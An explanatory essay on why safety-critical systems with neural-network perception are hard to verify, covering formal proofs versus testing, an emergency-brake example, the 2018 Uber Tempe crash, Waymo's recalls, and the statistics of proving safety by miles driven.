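# Why safety-critical AI systems need guarantees, and why learned perception is hard to verify

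## Formal guarantees, testing and machine-learned perception

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or comparable harm, such as the brakes of a car or the flight controls of an aircraft. Engineers have two main ways to gain confidence in such a system. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and checking what happens. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a precise requirement in every case in a stated set. Both methods developed around hardware and software that people had designed piece by piece. Many newer systems perceive their surroundings with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, cite adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as examples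 already in use.

### A question with three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as checking whether a model of a system, S, satisfies a property Φ (the Greek letter phi) when it runs in a model of its environment, E. The environment is whatever the system interacts with, and Φ is a requirement written in mathematical language. A program called a verifier tries to determine whether Φ holds. If it does, the verifier sometimes produces a proof that others can check. If it doesn't, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a particular run in which Φ fails. In practice, the verifier also often runs out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

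Binary search, a standard way of finding an entry in a sorted list, shows both answers on a small scale. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, and computes the middle like this:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in a 1986 textbook, and tested it too. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that Bentley's version had a bug, and that his own version in the Java standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. The bug appears when a sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary Java integer can hold, and wraps round to a negative number.

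In the three-input scheme, S is that one line of code, E is every pair of positions that a Java integer can hold with 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and Φ is the requirement that `mid` lie between `low` and `high`. The counterexample is low = high = 1,073,741,824. The sum is one more than the limit, so it wraps to −2,147,483,648. Half of that is −1,073,741,824, and the program tries to read a list entry at a negative position. The bug stayed hidden because lists with a billion entries were rare. Automated tools can now find it. The documentation of SBV, a theorem-proving library for the Haskell language, shows the library detecting this overflow.

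A short proof shows that Bloch's fix, `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`, never overflows. Both positions lie between 0 and the limit, and `low` is at most `high`, so `high - low` also lies between 0 and the limit and cannot overflow. Half of that difference, rounded down, is at least 0 and at most `high - low`, so adding `low` gives a number between `low` and `high`, inclusive. The proof covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of positions, which would take about 73 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

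Bentley's proof failed because it assumed that the original line computes the average of two positions. That holds for mathematical integers, but integers in a computer have a maximum size, and the line gives the wrong result when the sum of the positions exceeds it. The reasoning was sound for a model that left out this limit.

Larger proofs also depend on assumptions, though a careful team can list them. *seL4*, a research article on the operating-system kernel of the same name (the core program that controls access to the hardware), reports a machine-checked proof covering 8,700 lines of C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works as modelled, that some hand-written low-level code is correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a proper initial state. Anyone relying on the kernel can review these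 assumptions one by one, which is much less work than reading all the code. But someone still has to check them by other means, because no proof extends to the physical machine.

Testing and formal verification have opposite strengths. A passing test covers only its own case. But a test runs the real program on real hardware, including everything a model may have left out, and one failing test disproves a claim of correctness as conclusively as any verifier could. Bloch concluded that programmers need both.

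### Neural networks and perception

A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Other simple functions can be used instead of the "replace with zero" step. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a camera image, the first inputs are pixel values, so a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels supplies 1,024 numbers. The last layer might output a single number, such as the distance in metres to whatever is ahead.

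Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a training set, a collection of images that each come with the right answer. A training program runs the network on some of the images and computes a loss L, for instance the average squared gap between the network's distances and the true ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

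w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many thousands of such steps, the formula fits the training images well, but the procedure doesn't directly constrain its output on any other image. To find out how the network does on other images, developers run it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) defines the error rate of a yes-or-no network as the number of false alarms plus misses, divided by the number of test examples. Because this rate is an average, two networks with the same rate can fail on quite different images, and the rate may not hold for images unlike those in the test set.

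A machine's perception component turns sensor data into estimates of what is there and where. Mitra and colleagues write s for the actual state of the world (the ground truth) and s_est for the network's estimate of it. Some components output labels, such as "car" or "no car", while others output positions and distances. In either case, the rest of the machine acts on s_est because s is not available to it.

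Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describes a simulated car approaching a broken-down vehicle. The perception component estimated the distance at 14.5 metres when it was actually 30. The car was supposed to begin a lane change once the distance fell below 15 metres, so the error was enough to trigger the manoeuvre far too early. The bad estimate came from applying the component's learned weights to that image, so there is no faulty line of code to find, unlike in the binary search example.

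### An emergency brake in closed loop

Dreossi and colleagues studied failures of this kind in an automatic emergency brake, which is the running example for the rest of this subject. A camera takes a picture of the road, and a neural network uses it to detect any obstacle and estimate its distance. A controller, which is an ordinary program, uses that result and the car's speed to compute how hard to brake. The car slows down, which changes the camera's next picture, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop.

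The conventional parts of the loop take very little writing down. In a version that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed, the state is just the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v. The loop runs 20 times a second, and in each cycle of 0.05 seconds

d ← d − 0.05 · v

v ← v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u)

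where u is the braking command, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The car loses 2.53 metres per second of speed every second without braking and 7.93 with full braking.

The loop matters because the same perception error can be harmless at one distance and cause a crash at another. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car under full braking needs about 25 metres to stop. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in ten consecutive frames, or half a second. If the misses begin 100 metres away, the car still has room to stop. If they begin 31 metres away, the car travels nearly 10 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 13 km/h. A test set would count the ten misses the same way in both cases. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that good benchmark results for one model do not establish that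 the whole system behaves correctly.

To verify the brake, someone has to supply S, E and Φ.

The requirement Φ is harder to write than it looks. Dreossi and colleagues require the distance to the obstacle ahead to stay above 5 metres throughout a run, without mentioning pixels or networks. A car waiting two metres behind another in a traffic queue violates this requirement, and a car that never sets off satisfies it. The developers of seL4 warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A requirement for the network alone is even harder to write, because nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues therefore advise placing the formal requirement on the whole system, where distance can be defined.

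S includes the network, and Mitra and colleagues judge that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters, are too large to verify formally. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. Dreossi and colleagues count 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number more than four million digits long. Size is an obstacle partly because trained weights lack a structure that one can reason about. Binary search also had too many pairs of positions to try, but a person had built the program with such a structure, so a few lines of reasoning covered them all. Trained weights also change whenever developers retrain the network, and a proof about the old weights does not automatically carry over.

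E is probably the hardest of the three to model. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables, let alone describe how they behave. The traditional way to handle such uncertainty, letting the environment do anything within broad limits and proving safety regardless, works poorly on a road. If the model allows a pedestrian to appear one metre in front of the bumper at any moment, no brake is safe, and the verifier keeps returning counterexamples that would hardly ever happen. E also has to include what the camera would record in each situation. Akinwande and colleagues call modelling the environment the main obstacle to verifying vision-based systems.

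Developers can make E smaller by limiting the conditions under which they promise the system will work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using a definition from the engineering body SAE, describes an automated driving system's operational design domain as the set of operating conditions under which the system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives as examples a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings, and a vehicle that drives only inside a fixed area, by daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Such limits rule out many cases, but they are not yet a mathematical model, because a verifier cannot use "daylight" until it is defined as a specific set of images.

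Seshia and colleagues group the challenges into five: modelling an environment that is uncertain and partly unknown; writing the formal specification; modelling a system that learns; building computational engines that scale to the training, testing and verification of such systems; and designing systems to be correct by construction, with verification as part of the design process.

### Four kinds of guarantee

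People use the word "guarantee" for claims of quite different strength. Four kinds of claim are common in work on systems like the emergency brake.

The repaired binary search has a proof over all cases. Akinwande and colleagues obtained something like it for a small emergency brake with grey images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For 6,536 of these, they proved that the car stops in time from every start in the cell, whatever images the modelled camera produces. In each of the other 3,464, they found at least one run that fails. The analysis took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. But the modelled camera is a second neural network standing in for the real camera, and the researchers say that no formal guarantee connects the two. A proof over all cases depends on S and E being faithful, on Φ being what people wanted,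 and on the verifier working properly.

A proved bound on a probability weakens the claim from "never" to "rarely". For the brake it might read: the chance of coming within 5 metres of the obstacle during a run is at most one in a million. Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers derived figures of this type for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They ran the network on a representative set of images and counted how often each true position led to each estimated position. They put those frequencies into a model of the aircraft and its controller, and a program called a probabilistic model checker computed the chance of leaving the taxiway. The computation is exact mathematics, but the frequencies that go into it are measurements, and the result is only as good as they are. (The aircraft study attached confidence intervals for this reason.)

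A model like this also typically assumes that errors are independent of one another, given the true position. If the emergency brake's network misses the obstacle in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But if fog causes the misses, one miss makes the next very likely, and ten in a row may be nearly as common as a single miss.

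A statistical confidence statement comes from sampling and requires no model of the network's internals. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen simulated runs of the brake produce no failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. At that confidence level, the method can give a wrong bound through bad luck about one time in twenty. It also requires the runs to be a random sample of the conditions the car will meet.

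That requirement rules out more test results than one might expect. Seshia reports a study of a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, in which 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated the safety requirement. The software was deliberately searching for failures, a method called falsification, which is good for finding counterexamples but means that the 2% doesn't estimate how often the car would fail in use. When the team repeated selected cases with a real car on a test track, 93.5% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there. The simulator was evidently a decent model of the environment, though some way from perfect.

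A runtime safeguard is meant to keep the system safe without proving that the network is right. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee drives the system, a monitor checks whether that is still safe, and a simpler safe controller takes over if it is not. For the emergency brake, the backup could be full braking as soon as the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance plus 5 metres and a small allowance for delay. A rule this short allows the same kind of proof as binary search. Opinions differ on how much of the safeguard itself needs proof. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one approach requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while another requires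 no verified backup, provided the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed.

All of this assumes that the monitor triggers in time and that the backup can still keep the car safe when it does. With learned perception, the monitor may get the remaining distance from the same network as the brake, in which case neither responds if the network misses an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail on the same occasion. A monitor can also check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain, but only from what the car can measure. Mitra and colleagues describe how to train the monitor to predict departures from the domain using only variables that the car can measure reliably while driving.

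## Why these systems are said to need guarantees

All of these guarantees take far more work than a test drive. Their advocates say they are needed because so many different things can happen to a machine outside a controlled setting. A robot on an assembly line meets only what its engineers have arranged, but a car in a city can meet things nobody planned for. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that this variety rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to check such systems. Their paper gives the consensus view of a working group within the IEEE, an international engineering body.

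### The argument step by step

Written out as numbered premises, the argument is short:

1. One failure of the system can be catastrophic.
2. Conflicting goals, perception, situation awareness and social or regulatory context make the situations that the system may face open-ended.
3. Tests check only some of those situations.
4. A proof covers every situation in a stated set.
5. Therefore the system needs a proof.

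Leahy and colleagues do not go this far. They count testing and simulation as forms of verification alongside proof, and they accept that formal verification may not be possible for many complex systems. The blunt version is still useful because it makes a missing step easy to spot. The conclusion follows only if the stated set contains the situations that the system will meet on the road and describes them accurately, and nothing in the list establishes this. Bentley's proof of binary search failed because its assumptions did not match the conditions the program met in use.

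People distrust tests because these systems face open-ended situations, but that also makes it hard to specify the real-world situations a proof should cover. If engineers can write down everything that might happen to a car, its situations are not so open-ended. Otherwise, a proof leaves out some of what will happen, just as a test programme does.

Part of the difficulty is that "open-ended" covers two different conditions. In the first, situations are too numerous to test individually but easy to describe, such as the infinitely many combinations of starting distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. In the second, nobody can describe all the situations because some have never occurred to anyone. Leahy and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and point out that nobody can model an aspect of the environment that they don't know about. Proof has a large advantage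 over testing in the first case but none in the second, where driving on real roads may reveal more because it can produce situations nobody has imagined.

A coarse enough description can cover some things that nobody has thought of. Suppose a proof about the emergency brake assumes only that any object near the road may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof then covers a walking adult, a rolling pram and a person in a costume without defining any of them. But the car would have to slow down for nearly everyone standing on the pavement, because it needs about 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, and such an object could move 7.5 metres in that time. Designers avoid this by assuming more about what people and vehicles will do, but each added assumption is another way that real events can fall outside what the proof covers.

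The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harm. A fatal car crash usually kills one person or a few, whereas an airliner crash can kill hundreds. The more harm a single failure does, the less acceptable it is to discover failures by waiting for them to happen.

### Four features that multiply the situations

Leahy and colleagues group the difficulties under two headings, uncertainty and context. Dividing them into four is more useful for reading accident reports, because each of the four needs a different fix.

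A system has conflicting goals when meeting one requirement makes it more likely to break another. An automatic emergency brake should stop the car for every obstacle but not brake hard when there is none, because a vehicle behind may run into the car. Someone has to rank these goals or set a threshold between them, and a bad choice leads to bad behaviour even when all the system's information is correct.

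Perception fails when an estimate differs from the actual state of the world, as when the simulated car in Seshia's example misjudged its distance from a broken-down vehicle.

Situation awareness is a term from the study of pilots and other human operators. In the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The perception component already handles the lowest level, so "situation awareness" here means only understanding and projection. A camera system might locate, to within a centimetre, a ball rolling into the street, while the software that uses this position makes no allowance for a child running after it.

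Social and regulatory context consists of the laws, orders and customs that determine what a system ought to do, given the physical facts. Plastic cones would hardly slow a car down, but drivers stay out of a coned-off lane because people have agreed on what cones mean. As Leahy and colleagues explain, engineers traditionally dealt with legality while designing a system and left it out of verification. Once a system makes its own decisions, those decisions determine whether it obeys the law, so someone has to turn legal and social duties into requirements that a verifier can check. They add that conduct a person would find obviously reasonable is very difficult to write down as requirements of this kind.

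To tell which of the four caused a given failure, one can imagine repairing the system in stages. The first repair gives it the true position, speed and type of everything around it. If it would then have acted correctly, perception was at fault. If not, the second repair adds a correct account of what those things are doing and will do next, which fixes situation awareness. The third adds the rules that apply at that place and time. If the system would still have done the wrong thing, its goals are in the wrong order. Many failures have more than one possible repair, and the exercise needs records from inside the system, which companies seldom publish.

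### The Tempe crash of 2018

Such records exist for one fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on, the system's labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

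| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
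| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The software did not detect this because each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving sideways. By default, it then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

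For much of this time the car could have stopped. NTSB put it 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds, when it was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would therefore take 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres, and stopping from the remaining 15 metres per second would take another 16 or so:

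26 + 15.1² / (2 · 7) ≈ 42 metres

By the same calculation, the car still had room at 2.6 seconds, with roughly 48 metres left. It had about 22 metres left at 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision.

Uber designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for braking beyond those limits, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the limited braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road,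 enough to stop it in some 21 metres once the brakes were fully applied, so hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact might have reduced the crash to a low-speed one.

All four features played a part. The sensors tracked the woman's position until the crash, but the system labeled her wrongly, which is a perception failure. A steady "pedestrian" label might have saved her. A steady record of her movement under any label might also have saved her, and the lack of one is a failure of projection. Uber weighed its fear of false alarms against the need to brake, which is a conflict of goals.

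Contrary to the usual retelling, the software made some provision for jaywalkers. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk an explicit goal, such as reaching the other side, but it could predict a crossing from their speed and direction. To do so, it had to keep detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians, which it never did in this case. The street was also ambiguous. Signs on the central reservation directed people to use the crosswalk, but a decorative brick pattern between the signs looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

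The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not any of this, as the probable cause. She failed to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked what they were doing, and switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

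The crash needs to be treated carefully as evidence for the argument, because the system was a prototype that everyone expected to make mistakes, and it relied on a person to guard against them. The road, the speed and the darkness were within the conditions Uber had set for testing, so the car was inside its operational design domain when its predictions failed.

### Waymo's recalls of November 2026

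Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with no one in the driver's seat, so its failures cannot come down to a distracted operator. On 19 November 2026 it filed two recalls in the United States, one about closed freeway lanes and one about officers directing traffic. (A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, and for Waymo it usually means new software.)

The closed-lane problem started in April, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described these events in a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and by 29 June it had updated all 3,871 affected cars. The new software was meant to recognise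 construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one.

It didn't solve the problem. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy. The company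 says the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

In its summer filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are different faults. In the first, the car recognises the closed lane but enters it to avoid something else, so its goals are in the wrong order. The second is a problem with perception, understanding or context. Cars that pass between cones have presumably detected them as objects, which would suggest that the software failed to work out what a row of cones meant. But that is a guess, and the public filings don't show which component was responsible in May or in November.

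The California ban also followed an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Rivers says the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. There was some space beside the slow vehicles, but a human driver would stay behind them because they belong to the police and are blocking the road on purpose. This looks like a failure to account for social context, but it could equally have begun with perception, if the software never identified the vehicles as police cars.

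The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The case seems to involve both context and situation awareness. The authority of a signal depends on context, since police can direct drivers to disregard the posted rules. Situation awareness matters because an order to wait still holds when the person who gave it is briefly out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether the car lost track of the officer or kept track and drew the wrong conclusion.

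The records on school buses are much clearer, at least for the early cases. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In late 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the causes. Waymo's software already had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to comply with the rule. So the cars responded to the bus correctly at first, but the software then made a wrong prediction and ranked the rule about priority vehicles above staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations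 and no collisions.

Waymo's update, which reached every affected car by 17 November 2025, made the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over keeping out of the way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. The cause of those later violations is not public.

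### Better engineering, human drivers and averages

The Tempe crash supports the view that the companies in these cases needed better engineering rather than proofs. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. It also re-enabled the manufacturer's emergency braking and put a second operator back in the car. None of these changes required a formal proof, and a simulated test in which an object's label kept changing would probably have exposed the main flaw. NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system and that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, but it did not ask anyone for a formal proof.

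Waymo's record gives the objection less support. The company diagnosed the closed-lane and school-bus problems, repaired them and updated the whole fleet, but its cars kept making the same kinds of mistakes. Fixing failures that have already occurred evidently doesn't always prevent similar ones. A proof might not have worked either, because proving that a car never enters a closed lane requires defining a closed lane in terms that software can compute, covering cones at any spacing, signs, barriers and a parked police car. If Waymo's engineers had a complete definition, they could have programmed the cars to use it.

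Formal methods look more promising for narrower claims, such as "changing an object's label never erases its past positions" or "while the software registers a school bus with flashing red lights, no other rule can set the car moving". Where people have written the relevant code by hand, these are claims about ordinary program logic, like those the seL4 team proved. Proving either one would have ruled out a failure that happened, though the school-bus proof would not help when the perception component missed the lights. The objection is therefore a reason not to demand proof of everything, but it doesn't count against proving particular properties that engineers can already state.

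A short road test gives much less reason for confidence in software than in a human driver. People who doubt the need for proof also point out that states license teenagers after such a test, without any proof of how their brains work. Examiners can rely on the test because people have so much in common. A candidate who stops for one police officer will almost certainly stop for another in a different uniform. In the school-bus failures, by contrast, a change to one part of the program exposed a fault in how it worked with another part.

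Numbers matter too, because every car in a fleet may have the same flaw. Suppose 3,000 human drivers come to an oddly marked lane closure, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading it. On average three will drive in, and almost never more than ten. Now suppose that 3,000 cars run identical software, and that one closure in a thousand confuses it. The average is still three cars per closure, but it now consists of 999 closures where nothing happens and one where all 3,000 drive in. For N vehicles and an error probability p, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

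√(N · p · (1 − p)) ≈ 1.7 for the independent drivers, and

N · √(p · (1 − p)) ≈ 95 for the identical cars.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since no two cars approach a closure in the same way. But seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day, and the August 2025 software release put the school-bus flaw into 3,067 cars.

Shared software also lets a company fix every car quickly. Waymo installed its repair in all those cars in under two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. Still, the shared flaw is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a fleet than for a single driver, to demand it again for each release, and to introduce new software a few cars at a time. Proof is one way to supply that evidence, but not necessarily the only one.

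The most serious objection to requiring a guarantee is that a system without one may still be safer on average than human drivers. Waymo says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. If that is right, more people will be injured while such cars are held back for a proof. For example, if a system would halve the 100 deaths a year on some group of roads, each year spent waiting for a proof would mean 50 deaths it would have prevented, and the proof may never arrive.

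However, a system that halves deaths overall could still double them among road workers, who never chose to ride in it. California's regulator acted on a specific danger of this kind when it called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The cars kept entering areas where construction workers were present, although no one had been injured. The order did not cover city streets. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but still decided to go ahead with the 2025 recall.

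How far an average can replace a proof depends mainly on how much harm one failure can do. Car crashes are frequent but each does limited harm, so a fleet can build up a safety record without a disaster, which weakens the case for demanding proof of the whole system. The case is stronger for a machine whose first serious failure could kill hundreds of people, because there may be no acceptable way to collect such a record. Even for cars, an average describes only the software that was running when the company collected the data. The school-bus behaviour first appeared in a new release, and good results from earlier releases would not have predicted it.

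## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Testing can be adequate even though it checks only some of the situations a system may face, a limit that the argument for proof relies on. Pollsters question a thousand voters out of millions and still get useful answers, because a random sample carries information about the voters they didn't ask. Cars on public roads sample situations in a similar way, including situations that nobody thought to write down. The rarer the failures have to be, the larger the sample has to be.

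### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour is independent of every other hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would manage it only 5% of the time:

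e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The same formula, with runs in place of hours, gives the bound of 0.3% from 1,000 failure-free simulations of the emergency brake.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that figure takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand. The requirement is reasonable, because even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of such a failure over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

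Cars have an easier target because human drivers kill people fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

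A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail this test, because at a failure rate of λ it averages three failures in 3/λ hours. A system twice as safe as required passes without a failure 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe does so 74% of the time. Testing an airliner this way would mean risking several crashes to find out whether it was safe enough.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA looked for ways around this arithmetic. Their example was a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

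One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over five repairs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time.

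### Deaths during the test, and comparisons with people

The test can continue after a death, but it must cover more miles. By the same reasoning as before, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

Measuring the death rate is much harder than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. Showing that self-driving cars are safer than people can take even longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of demonstrating a difference. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the rate were only 5% lower. The human rate also changes over time. It fell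 from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles got safer.

The estimates reach billions of miles because they assume a small improvement in a rare outcome. If self-driving cars had a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, they would have a good chance of proving that their rate was lower within about 580 million miles, according to an exact version of the calculation. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so even a 20% reduction in the injury rate would show up after 161 million miles.

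The 400-year estimate also assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Derek Jones, a software researcher, pointed out in an online discussion that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on each of 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it gets permission to operate on a large scale. He compared this to certifying a new type of airliner. Regulators know from past statistics that most large airliners have been safe, but they have to decide whether the new type will also be safe or will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

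### Why two sensors are not a million times better than none

Redundancy could avoid such long tests if the redundant channels fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and the car hits someone only when both miss. Establishing that rate for one channel takes only about 3,000 failure-free encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of one in a million, which would have taken 3 million encounters to test directly.

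Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider a system in which three separately written programs vote on each output. Each program runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the chance is about one in 280.

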